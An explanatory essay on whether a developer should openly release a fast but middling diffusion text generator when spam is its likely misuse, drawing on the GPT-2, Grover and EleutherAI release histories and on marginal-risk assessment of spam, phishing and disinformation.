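# Deciding whether to release an open text generator when the main misuse is spam

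## What an openly released text generator is, and what counts as spam

A text generator, or language model, is a program that continues a text or answers an instruction in ordinary language. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the model itself for anyone to download and run, which is called an open release. Developers cannot undo an open release, so they have to judge beforehand what people will do with the model. The main worry with the strongest models is that they could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Many smaller models are too weak for that but still produce clean, plausible prose very quickly, and their most likely misuse is spam and bulk filler text.

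### Weights, tokens and sampling

The developer publishes a file of numbers. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and training adjusts the numbers in that chain, called weights, until the output resembles human writing. A saved file of the weights is called a checkpoint, and anyone with the checkpoint and some free software to run it has the model. DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google, has 25.2 billion weights, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The release announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), puts the memory it needs in compressed form at under 18 gigabytes, which a high-end consumer graphics card can supply.

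Language models process and produce text as tokens, which may be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. After "The shop opens at", a model might give "nine" a probability of 40 per cent and "ten" 25 per cent, with the rest divided among thousands of other tokens. Because each pick is random, the same instruction can produce a different text each time. Someone with an offer to advertise can therefore get ten thousand wordings of it without writing any of them.

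### Two ways of producing the same sentence

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, from left to right, with each token depending on the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Generating a text of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes through the network. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also never revises earlier tokens, so an early mistake stays in the text and can cause more mistakes later.

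A diffusion language model works on a whole stretch of text at once. During training, software damages ordinary sentences step by step until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the damage. To generate text, the model starts from noise and cleans it up over several passes. The noise can be blanks, which the model fills in, or random tokens, which it replaces. DiffusionGemma uses random tokens and works on blocks of 256 tokens at a time.

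The table shows a simplified case, with each word treated as one token.

| Pass | Autoregressive model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (nothing) | lamp river seven of blue |
| 1 | The | The shops opens of nine |
| 2 | The shop | The shop opens at nine |
| 3 | The shop opens | (finished) |
| 4 | The shop opens at | |
| 5 | The shop opens at nine | |

The error in the first diffusion pass, "shops opens", is typical. The model chooses all the tokens of a pass at the same time, so no choice can take account of the others. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been correct. A later pass can fix the error if the method allows revision, as random-token diffusion does at every position. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes how, in the simplest blank-filling method, a filled-in word stays locked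 even when the words around it change. Developers get round this by blanking out some finished words so that the model can fill them in again.

For longer texts, DiffusionGemma combines the two approaches. It finishes one block, adds it to the text so far and starts on the next, so it is autoregressive from block to block and parallel within each block.

Diffusion is attractive because it is fast, since the number of passes no longer grows with every token. DiffusionGemma needs about a dozen passes for a block of 256 tokens. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag acknowledge that its output is worse than that of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model Google built it from, and they recommend Gemma 4 where quality matters most. A fast model of middling quality is a good tool for interactive editing. It might also suit someone who wants a lot of text and doesn't much care how good it is, although answering one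 user quickly doesn't necessarily make it cheap to generate millions of messages.

### What changes once the weights are public

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can read the requests, close abusers' accounts, fix faults and switch the model off. It gives up these controls if it publishes the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls a model open when its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private or attaches conditions to use. It lists five properties that distinguish open models, all of them relevant to spam.

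Releasing a model's weights is a serious decision mainly because nobody can recall them. A developer can ask the download site to take the file down, but existing copies will still work and their owners can pass them on. The developer also can't see what people do with those copies. Some monitoring may still be possible when customers run the model on a commercial hosting service, because the host knows which models it serves and could cooperate with the developer. That monitoring doesn't cover spammers who run the model on their own graphics cards at home.

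Running a text generator privately also has a legitimate use. A hospital or bank can use one to process confidential documents on its own machines without sending them to anyone.

The fourth property is that anyone with the weights can modify the model freely. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Google DeepMind presents this as a main benefit of DiffusionGemma, and within weeks of the release outside developers had adapted the model to recognize speech and to draft radiology reports. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can also fine-tune away the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but that closed models have a similar weakness when their developers offer fine-tuning as a service. This matters less for spam than it would for weapons, because the abuse lies in sending an email to millions of strangers, and a request to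 write one advertising discount sunglasses gives a model little reason to refuse.

The remaining property is broader access. Developers sometimes restrict who may download a model, but they struggle to enforce the restriction. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as an example. Licence terms that forbid certain uses are also hard to enforce, since a malicious user can ignore them. The need for suitable hardware and some skill still keeps some people out.

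These properties also explain the benefits of openness. Researchers can inspect their own copy of the model, small firms can build on it without asking permission, and power over what models may do is less concentrated. A developer who withholds a model to prevent spam also gives up these benefits.

### Defining spam and low-quality content

In email, spam has a settled definition. Spamhaus, whose blocklists mail providers use to filter messages, defines it as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. Either feature alone is normal, as in an unsolicited job enquiry or a bulk newsletter to subscribers. Spamhaus calls spam an issue "about consent, not content", so what a message contains makes no difference to whether it is spam.

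Consent is little help in identifying spam web pages, because people visit pages rather than receive them. Google's spam policies for web search instead prohibit "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. An earlier Google policy singled out automatically generated text, but Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) replaced it with a rule that applies whether people, software or both produced the pages.

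For a release decision, it makes sense to combine the two traditions and define spam as unsolicited or search-baiting text sent or posted in bulk, where each item is worth very little. Low-quality content at scale is a wider category that covers text published in quantity to attract traffic, payment or credit, with little care for its use to readers. Neither definition requires a machine author. People wrote spam by hand and from templates long before language models existed, and most uses of a language model have nothing to do with spam.

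The popular word for much of this material is "slop". Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025 and defined it, according to Fortune (2025), as low-quality digital content that is usually produced in quantity with AI. The word is too loose to base a release decision on. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, observe that readers perceive some human writing, but not all AI text, as slop. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, studied 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term and found users disputing where it applied, with some defending good AI work against the label. A developer who tried to count slop would partly be measuring taste. Consent, quantity and purpose are easier to establish, though purpose often requires some inference.

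### Four hard cases

Suppose a shop uses a model to write accurate descriptions of its 3,000 products. This is bulk text, but it helps buyers choose, and it isn't spam under either definition. Google's guidance on generative AI permits such pages, and its service for merchants requires shops to label AI-generated titles and descriptions. Now suppose the shop uses the same model, at the same cost, to publish 3,000 nearly identical pages, one for every town in the country, all leading to the same order form. Those pages exist to attract search traffic, and they count as spam.

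**A newsletter polished by a model** is not spam, however artificial the prose, because its readers signed up for it. One letter a month is also not content at scale. The same text becomes spam if the publisher buys a list of addresses and mails it to people who never asked for it.

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password or a payment. Mass phishing is spam. An email that a criminal writes for one finance director, with details of a real invoice, is not spam because it is unsolicited but not bulk. A developer should assess it as fraud, and a single success may be worth a fortune. Language models make some cases harder to classify because they can personalise thousands of messages at once. Spamhaus describes bulk mail as "substantively identical", which such messages might not be. But in its discussion of unrequested sales emails,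 Spamhaus says that personalised messages are still spam if the sender automates the process and mails in bulk. That seems the right reading for phishing too, as long as the personal details are only inserted into a message that would suit any number of recipients. If models come to research and write a truly individual approach to each victim, those messages will no longer fit the definition of spam, and the expected gain from each will be higher.

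Political content does not exempt state propaganda from counting as spam. The University of Oregon course notes *The working definition of spam* expressly mention political and religious messages, so propaganda that arrives unrequested in a million inboxes is spam. If a ministry's staff publish a few slanted articles a day on a website for readers who seek them out, the site may be dishonest, but it is not spam. If the ministry fills hundreds of sites with machine-written articles to crowd search results, that is scaled content abuse. Google's policy now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search service, which a propagandist might try to influence by publishing pages that hardly any human will read. Even then, "spam" refers only to the mass publication, and the political deception is a separate harm that a count of junk pages doesn't measure.

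### Why spam is the misuse to expect from a weak but fluent model

Most serious misuse requires competence, but spam doesn't. A flawed plan for a cyberattack fails, and someone who lacks the skill to carry out the attack usually lacks the skill to correct the plan. If one spam message in a hundred is garbled, the sender loses only that message. Google DeepMind acknowledges that DiffusionGemma's answers tend to be short and that it occasionally gets stuck repeating a word, as in "the the the". Faults like these would annoy a programmer, but a spammer could delete the bad messages with a simple filter or send them anyway.

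Spam also needs quantity, because each item earns so little. Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so a campaign can make money even if nearly everyone ignores it. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers alone almost $20 billion, roughly a hundred times as much. The figures predate modern language models, but they show why a misuse that sounds trivial one message at a time can still matter in a release decision.

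In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) name three typical features of slop that closely fit this trade: it seems competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort than producing the same text without AI, and it suits mass production. They also argue that some of this material meets a real demand, since people want more niche content than human writers can afford to supply. This is a good reason not to treat every increase in machine-written text as a harm.

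Spammers may not need a new model. They managed for decades with templates, and writing the text may be a small part of their work compared with obtaining addresses and getting past filters. Calling spam the expected misuse of such a model means only that the model is good enough to write it. How much more spam a release would cause is an empirical question.

### The decision and its questions

The developer of such a model can publish the weights, publish only part of them, share them with selected people, or withhold them. A developer who waits can still publish later, but can't take the weights back once they are public. Waiting also prevents some research and other uses of the model, and it may achieve nothing if spammers already have equally good tools.

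So the developer needs to know which forms of release are available and how they turned out for earlier models. It also needs to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk this release would add to what existing models and older tools already allow. If the new model's main difference is speed, the developer has to work out how much the faster sampling reduces the cost of a message, and whether the text was ever a large part of that cost. It also needs to know how much email and web text is already written by machines, and whether cheaper generation has raised the total volume of spam or mostly replaced the older kind. These answers all matter because faster sampling would increase spam only if it saved spammers money and that saving led them to send more.

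Finally, the developer must choose tests to show, before release, how useful the model would be to spammers, and find out which safeguards still work in a copy that anyone can alter. It must also decide what to put in writing and what to watch after releasing the weights.

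## Withholding, staging, gating and open release: what earlier cases showed

There are five usual forms of release, and a developer can move from one to another over time.

| Form of release | What the developer gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding: nobody outside gets the model | Full control, and time to study the risks | Outside research and all honest use |
| Hosted access: people send requests to the developer's servers | A view of the requests, and the power to close accounts | Users who need to inspect, alter or privately run the model |
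| Gated access: approved applicants get the weights | Study of the model itself by outside researchers | Time spent on vetting, and users without the right credentials |
| Staged release: smaller or weaker versions come out first | Experience with weak versions before strong ones are public | Months of honest use of the strong versions |
| Open release: anyone can download the weights | The widest possible research and use | Any means of recalling copies |

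Withholding fails when someone else builds an equivalent model, as happened to OpenAI in 2019. Hosting and gating can fail more suddenly, through a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

Meta tried gating with two families of language models. In May 2022 it let anyone download the smaller versions of OPT, but researchers had to apply for the largest, which had 175 billion weights. The model card in *OPT* (2022) specifies a non-commercial licence for all of them. Meta also asked researchers to apply for LLaMA in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) had warned in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that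 every additional partner makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 26 per cent with 30 recipients and over 99 per cent with 500. Gating can work for a study by a few dozen teams, but it is a poor way to distribute a model widely.

Some open releases come with rules. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published its model BLOOM in July 2022 under a licence that forbids certain uses. Nearly every spammer would break the licence, because it prohibits spreading machine-generated text without saying that a machine wrote it.

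### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as DiffusionGemma, and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It also mentioned that the model could be fine-tuned on Amazon reviews to generate new ones with a chosen star rating and product category, a capability that a seller of fake reviews could use.

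The company called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and hoped to limit how many did so at first. It published the smallest version immediately and the others over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Weights in the model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for sampling |
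| May | 355 million | A large set of sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The models are the same.)

During the delay, OpenAI worked with four outside institutions. They either got the larger models under a legal agreement or could sample from them through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether people believed the output, the University of Texas at Austin studied detection, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists. The agreement banned commercial use and required partners to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days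 before submitting it.

#### Credibility

In an early credibility study at Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72 per cent of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, as OpenAI reported in August. But a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles the readers saw, and nobody can do that for a million spam messages.

Kreps and McCain's follow-up came closer to the conditions of spam. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models from the first sentence of a Times report about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text, and nobody chose among the results. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the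 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the largest model the top score and only 14 gave it to the 774-million model. One reader noticed that a story by the 355-million model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but no reader in the study expressed suspicion that the author wasn't human.

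OpenAI treated the small rise in credibility scores, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the largest model. This makes some sense for spam, because anyone who wanted believable filler could already use the 774-million-parameter version. However, the study measured whether people believe a news story, while a spammer needs clicks, replies or a search ranking.

#### Detection

OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 per cent of the time on text from the largest model, in a test where people had written half the samples. That isn't accurate enough for a mail provider. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, it would flag 50,000 of every million messages that people wrote. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

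Detection was also less reliable on short texts and on output from fine-tuned models. The detector reached roughly 90 per cent accuracy only on texts of about 70 words or more, and plenty of spam is shorter. A simpler detector was 76 per cent accurate on text from a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI's researchers had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Solaiman and colleagues were more reassured by the other signals that platforms use against abuse, such as how many accounts share an internet address and how long a user took to write a text. These signals don't depend on how well the text reads, and the researchers doubted that better text generation alone would be enough for major misuse.

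#### Monitoring

OpenAI also watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues considered three kinds of abuser: amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build something like a web-spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They found people discussing misuse, which they attributed mostly to press coverage, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people didn't seem to know much about machine learning. Some had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the researchers found no code or instructions for doing it. They also thought it was still hard to make the model consistently produce convincing template messages without a person checking them.

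When OpenAI released the largest model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### The argument over withholding

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, published essays on both sides. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows about it. For example, Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because people trusted photographs, but today everyone knows about Photoshop. Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent for direct misuse. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a herd of unicorns have a single horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. He worried that other laboratories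 would copy OpenAI's secrecy, which would slow research and make results harder to check. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date.

Public awareness is a weaker defence against spam than against forgery. People usually recognise the spam emails they delete, but those emails have still taken up their time and their mail provider's resources. Spammers who publish web pages may only need to fool a search engine. Awareness would reduce spam only if it cut responses enough to make campaigns unprofitable.

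Eric Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that people rely on written language far more than on photographs, so widespread distrust of text would do more damage. He was mainly concerned about astroturfing (faking public support). Fake comments in favour of repealing the American net neutrality rules had been recognisable because they used almost the same format each time. GPT-2 could have worded each one differently with little effort. Zelikman said this wasn't really about spam, but spammers whose messages keep getting caught by filters for repeated text would also want varied wording.

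He conceded that withholding the model wouldn't work for long. He expected an equivalent to appear online within a few months and recognised that governments and large companies could build their own. He hoped the delay would give lawmakers some time to respond and get researchers used to asking such questions before the stakes rose.

### The replicas

GPT-2 was not very hard to copy. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, attributed the difference between GPT-2 and OpenAI's previous model to scale. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights as the previous model, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors.

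Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was one of the first to try to replicate GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google lent him the expensive hardware for free. He planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after discussions with other researchers. In *Addendum* (2019) he reported that the copy was much weaker than the original anyway. On a test of predicting the next word in a long passage, his model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so having the published description and enough computing power did not guarantee success.

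Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) put the computing cost at about $50,000 and reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. The students published the weights, partly to show that OpenAI's release strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to replicate. The text collection they built for the project was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

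Withholding the largest GPT-2 delayed public access to a model like it by about six months, until a replica was released in August 2019. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, most of which kept quiet about it. For spam, the public replica matters much more than the private ones, because few spammers would pay $50,000 to train a language model but any of them could download the public one for free.

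### Grover and the case that release helps defenders

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that keeping generators private would leave defenders worse off. They built Grover, which writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. Readers rated propaganda rewritten by Grover as more trustworthy than the human version, at 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19. The researchers then trained several detectors, each on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones. The detector built from Grover was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best of the others.

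Rowan Zellers's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) added two practical reasons for release. The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build something bigger, and anyone who used Grover would still need a lot of human labour to keep its articles on message. The team published the smaller versions openly and shared the largest with over 30 research teams that applied. Zellers was unhappy with this arrangement because checking every applicant took a long time and the team had made up the rules by itself.

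The 92 per cent figure depends on having thousands of examples from the generator. When the detector had only a few examples from the largest Grover, its accuracy was around 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Adding text from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78 per cent. OpenAI's researchers got a different result with GPT-2, where a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to generate text, did better than one of the same size based on GPT-2.

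A developer can give defenders much of what they need by publishing a large set of sample texts, as OpenAI did in May 2019, six months before it released the full model. This weakens the case for releasing the weights. But samples are less useful against versions that abusers have fine-tuned, and defenders would need the weights to prepare for those.

Zellers and colleagues also expected that models able to generate text in any order might evade a detector like Grover, which processes text from left to right. Diffusion language models can generate text this way, so detectors trained on autoregressive text may not work on their output. Their developers would do well to publish samples early.

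### EleutherAI's reasons

OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only as a hosted service. In July 2020 Leahy and two others founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

EleutherAI defended releasing its models openly on safety grounds, arguing that researchers outside the big companies needed the weights of large models to study how they work. The group also believed that the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99 per cent of the damage on the day OpenAI published it, because it showed everyone with enough money that simply building a larger model would work. It argued that holding models back would not protect public debate from troll farms and recommendation algorithms, which were cheap and already in use. Leahy told VentureBeat that the price of producing convincing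 text would keep falling whether or not his group released anything.

The argument about the GPT-3 paper assumes that a small number of well-funded actors cause nearly all the harm and can train their own models. That may be true of state propaganda, but it fits spam badly. The whole spam trade took in only about $200 million a year by the estimate in the previous section, and a spammer who would never train a large model can easily use one that a volunteer group gives away. For spam, EleutherAI's case therefore depends mostly on Leahy's prediction about prices.

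### How little these cases reveal about spam

GPT-2 was a poor tool for spammers. OpenAI reported that it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and less often on unusual ones, whereas a template produces usable text every time. Spammers would probably have ignored GPT-2 in 2019, even if better models would later be very useful to them.

OpenAI's monitoring would also have missed most spam, because spammers have little reason to discuss their methods on a public forum or publish their code. To find out whether they were using GPT-2, someone would have had to test samples of real spam from before and after each release, with help from mail providers or search companies. Even that would have been difficult with the detectors of the time. If one spam message in a thousand came from GPT-2, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would raise about 50 false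 alarms for every GPT-2 message it caught.

GPT-2 doesn't offer a clean comparison between withholding and release, because the smallest version was public from the first day and the Brown replica appeared before OpenAI had finished its staged release. The case gives a fair idea of how long a developer can hold back a model that others know how to build, but it doesn't measure how much spam the delay prevented.

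Staging by size is also less useful for a model whose main advantage is speed. OpenAI's staged release let the company see how people reacted as the text got better. Releasing a smaller version of a fast model would reveal very little about what happens when text of the same quality gets cheaper. The nearest thing to an earlier stage for DiffusionGemma is Gemma 4, which Google had already published.

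### Release practice in 2025 and 2026

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model for almost six years. At the end of January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a reply that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights (quoted in Willison, 2025). When OpenAI was preparing its new open model, its chief operating officer said that developers, businesses and governments had asked for one (Lambert, *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*).

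Competition had also influenced the company's thinking. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board, which came out in a lawsuit. Altman wanted to release a model about as good as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before a rival did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. A developer's public reasons for a release may therefore leave out some of the real ones.

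OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day in August 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. Its tests before the release concentrated on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google published DiffusionGemma's weights with a model card describing its tests and limits. In releases like these, testing beforehand has largely replaced the months of monitoring that OpenAI tried in 2019, so a misuse that nobody tests for can easily go unexamined.

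Open release is still controversial. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi discusses a July 2026 dispute in which the objections concerned security and America's industrial lead. Artzi depends on open models for academic research but accepts that imperfect safeguards on closed models are better than none and that governments may find it easier to regulate a few large companies.

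Withholding a weak text generator would achieve less now than it did in 2019, though, because spammers can download Qwen 3.8 27B, an open Chinese model with eighteen times as many weights as the largest GPT-2. Willison was running it on a laptop in November 2026.

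## Judging what one more open model adds to the risk

Spammers can already download good text generators for free, so the developer of a new one has to work out its marginal risk, meaning the additional risk it creates, whether small or large. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for this that compares open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search.

The method comes from threat modelling in computer security, and it deals with one type of misuse at a time:

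1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A developer in 2026 should adjust the second step, because many open models are already public and whatever spammers do with them is part of the existing risk. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, took this view in the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open models, where it counted only what future releases would add to the weights already available.

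### One team and three comparisons

Suppose five university researchers have trained a diffusion language model with 3 billion weights. It runs on a gaming computer and produces text four times as fast as a free autoregressive model of the same size. Its prose is clean but clearly worse than that of Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.8 27B. The researchers want to publish the weights so others can study the method, and they expect spam to be the main misuse.

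The researchers should first compare the model with other open models, which spammers can also run privately. The new model's text is worse than theirs. Its speed should be compared with that of the fastest open model that writes well enough for spam, which may not be the most popular one. If the new model is only a quarter faster than DiffusionGemma, most of its fourfold speed advantage over ordinary models is already available to spammers.

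Spammers who lack the hardware or skill to run a model can use cheap commercial services instead. A provider can close a spammer's account, but it first has to spot the spammer among the marketers who ask for similar text.

The oldest alternative to a language model is a template, a message with interchangeable words or phrases at several points. A simple program picks one at each point. Ten points with three choices each give 3^10, or 59,049, versions. Any computer can produce them almost instantly, much faster than even a very fast language model. Language models are better at changing the structure of a message, writing about a new subject or answering a reply. A spammer who needs none of this, perhaps because the message only advertises discount sunglasses, gains little from any language model.

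### The threat and the existing risk

The likely abuser of the researchers' model is a person or small group with a modest budget and enough skill to install free software. A state agency or a large criminal business could afford something better. Draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommend that developers list every task an abuser has to complete and mark the ones where the model would help.

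An email spammer has to collect addresses, obtain servers or accounts to send from, write the messages, get them past filters and take the customers' money. The model can write the messages and may help get them past filters by varying the wording, but it doesn't help with the other tasks. Someone who fills websites with junk to earn advertising revenue has fewer other tasks, so writing is probably a larger part of the work. The researchers should therefore assess email spam and junk web pages separately.

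To judge the existing risk, the people deciding on the release need to estimate how much spam there is and how much damage it does. Examples of successful campaigns aren't enough, because they show that the misuse happens but not how common it is.

### Defences that work whoever wrote the message

Most defences against spam act when someone tries to deliver it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the filters in email services and operating systems can catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

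A mail provider checks much more than the text of a message. It looks up the sending server on blocklists such as Spamhaus's and checks whether the server has permission to send mail for the domain in the sender's address. It also examines links and attachments, compares the message with others that users have reported, and considers how recipients treated the sender's earlier mail. New wording can defeat a filter that searches for copies of a known message, but it doesn't improve the reputation of a server that has just started sending mail in bulk.

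Large providers also have rules for bulk senders. Since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate their domain, put a one-click unsubscribe link in marketing mail and keep spam reports below 0.3 per cent. Spammers can spread a campaign over many domains or use hijacked accounts, but they have to obtain the domains or accounts first, and a faster text generator doesn't help with that.

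Web spam has to get into search results to earn anything. Google can demote or remove a site that breaks its policy against scaled content abuse, whether a person or a model wrote the pages. Enforcement is imperfect, so a spammer may still profit from the pages that Google misses, and cheaper text could help the spammer by making it affordable to publish more of them.

Social networks and forums limit how often an account can post, and many require new users to give a phone number or solve a puzzle that is hard for software. If a forum allows ten posts a day from each new account, a spammer who wants to publish 100,000 posts a day needs 10,000 accounts, whether the posts come from a template, a slow model or a fast one.

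These defences are weakest at organisations that used to be protected mainly by the effort it takes to write. A small magazine that reads every submission, or a government office that reads every response to a public consultation, may have no filter. A large mail provider can buy more computers to filter ten times as many messages, but human readers can't easily read ten times as much. The researchers' model could therefore do more harm to these organisations than to the mail provider, even if they receive far fewer of its texts.

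### What the authors found on phishing and disinformation

Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven published studies, each about a different misuse. None was about ordinary bulk spam. The closest were two 2023 studies, one by Hazell on spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient) and one by Musser on disinformation. The table shows how fully Kapoor and colleagues judged each study to have covered the six steps.

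| Step | Hazell on spear phishing | Musser on disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Full | Full |
| Existing risk | Partial | Partial |
| Existing defences | Missing | Missing |
| Evidence of added risk | Missing | Missing |
| Ease of defence | Partial | Partial |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Missing | Full |

Hazell described criminals with little skill who plan a campaign and have a language model write the messages. Kapoor and colleagues found little in Hazell's study about how well email services and operating systems already stop such messages, and nothing about whether open models would help criminals get round those protections.

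Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues replied that this doesn't establish how much demand there is for such content or whether it influences anyone. They also thought, without giving figures, that distributing propaganda, which involves maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators, probably costs much more than writing it. If the same is true of spam, a faster generator would save spammers very little money.

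They judged six of the seven analyses incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish an increased risk by itself. It also can't establish that there is no increase.

The method doesn't always support release. In preliminary assessments, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open image models to make many such images, and defences were poor.

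#### A reader's objection

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked how the authors could find no evidence of marginal risk when Hazell had shown that language models can greatly scale up spear phishing. The authors answered that Hazell had shown only that models help write the emails, not that the emails get past existing defences or that open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

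The reader accepted this but still expected model-written emails to get through at least as often as human ones. The authors said that was quite possible and that they made no claim about it. The reader also thought closed models must be safer, because nobody can monitor an open model once someone removes its safeguards. One of the authors had thought so too at first, but later concluded the opposite. The text of a phishing email can be entirely innocent, since the harm is in the link or attachment, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any persuasive, personalised email would also refuse many honest marketers.

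The operator of a closed service can see a customer's login details and all their requests, and can compare them with those of other customers. This is particularly useful against spam, where the quantity is often more suspicious than the text. An account that requests 50,000 versions of the same loan offer stands out more than any single version would, although a legitimate advertiser might make a similar request.

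For the five researchers, however, the advantage of closed services makes little difference. A spammer who wants to avoid monitoring can already run Gemma 4 at home. If the researchers kept the new model on their own server, they could monitor its use, but the spammer would have no reason to use it there.

### Evidence for the new model, and possible responses

The researchers can't measure the effect of a release that hasn't happened. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that most research uses models that are already public and reveals relatively little about future ones. NIST suggests collecting evidence from similar models that are already in use. DiffusionGemma is the best candidate here. If mail providers found that spammers adopted it quickly, the researchers would have reason to expect the same of their own model. If spammers ignored it, a weaker model with a small speed advantage would probably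 interest them even less.

NIST's guidelines recommend comparing a model with the tools that abusers already have, and also considering whether it would lower the cost of an existing abuse or increase its scale. The new model writes worse than free alternatives, so it wouldn't make any single message more convincing. Its speed could still add to the risk if spammers accepted the worse text and the savings led them to send more.

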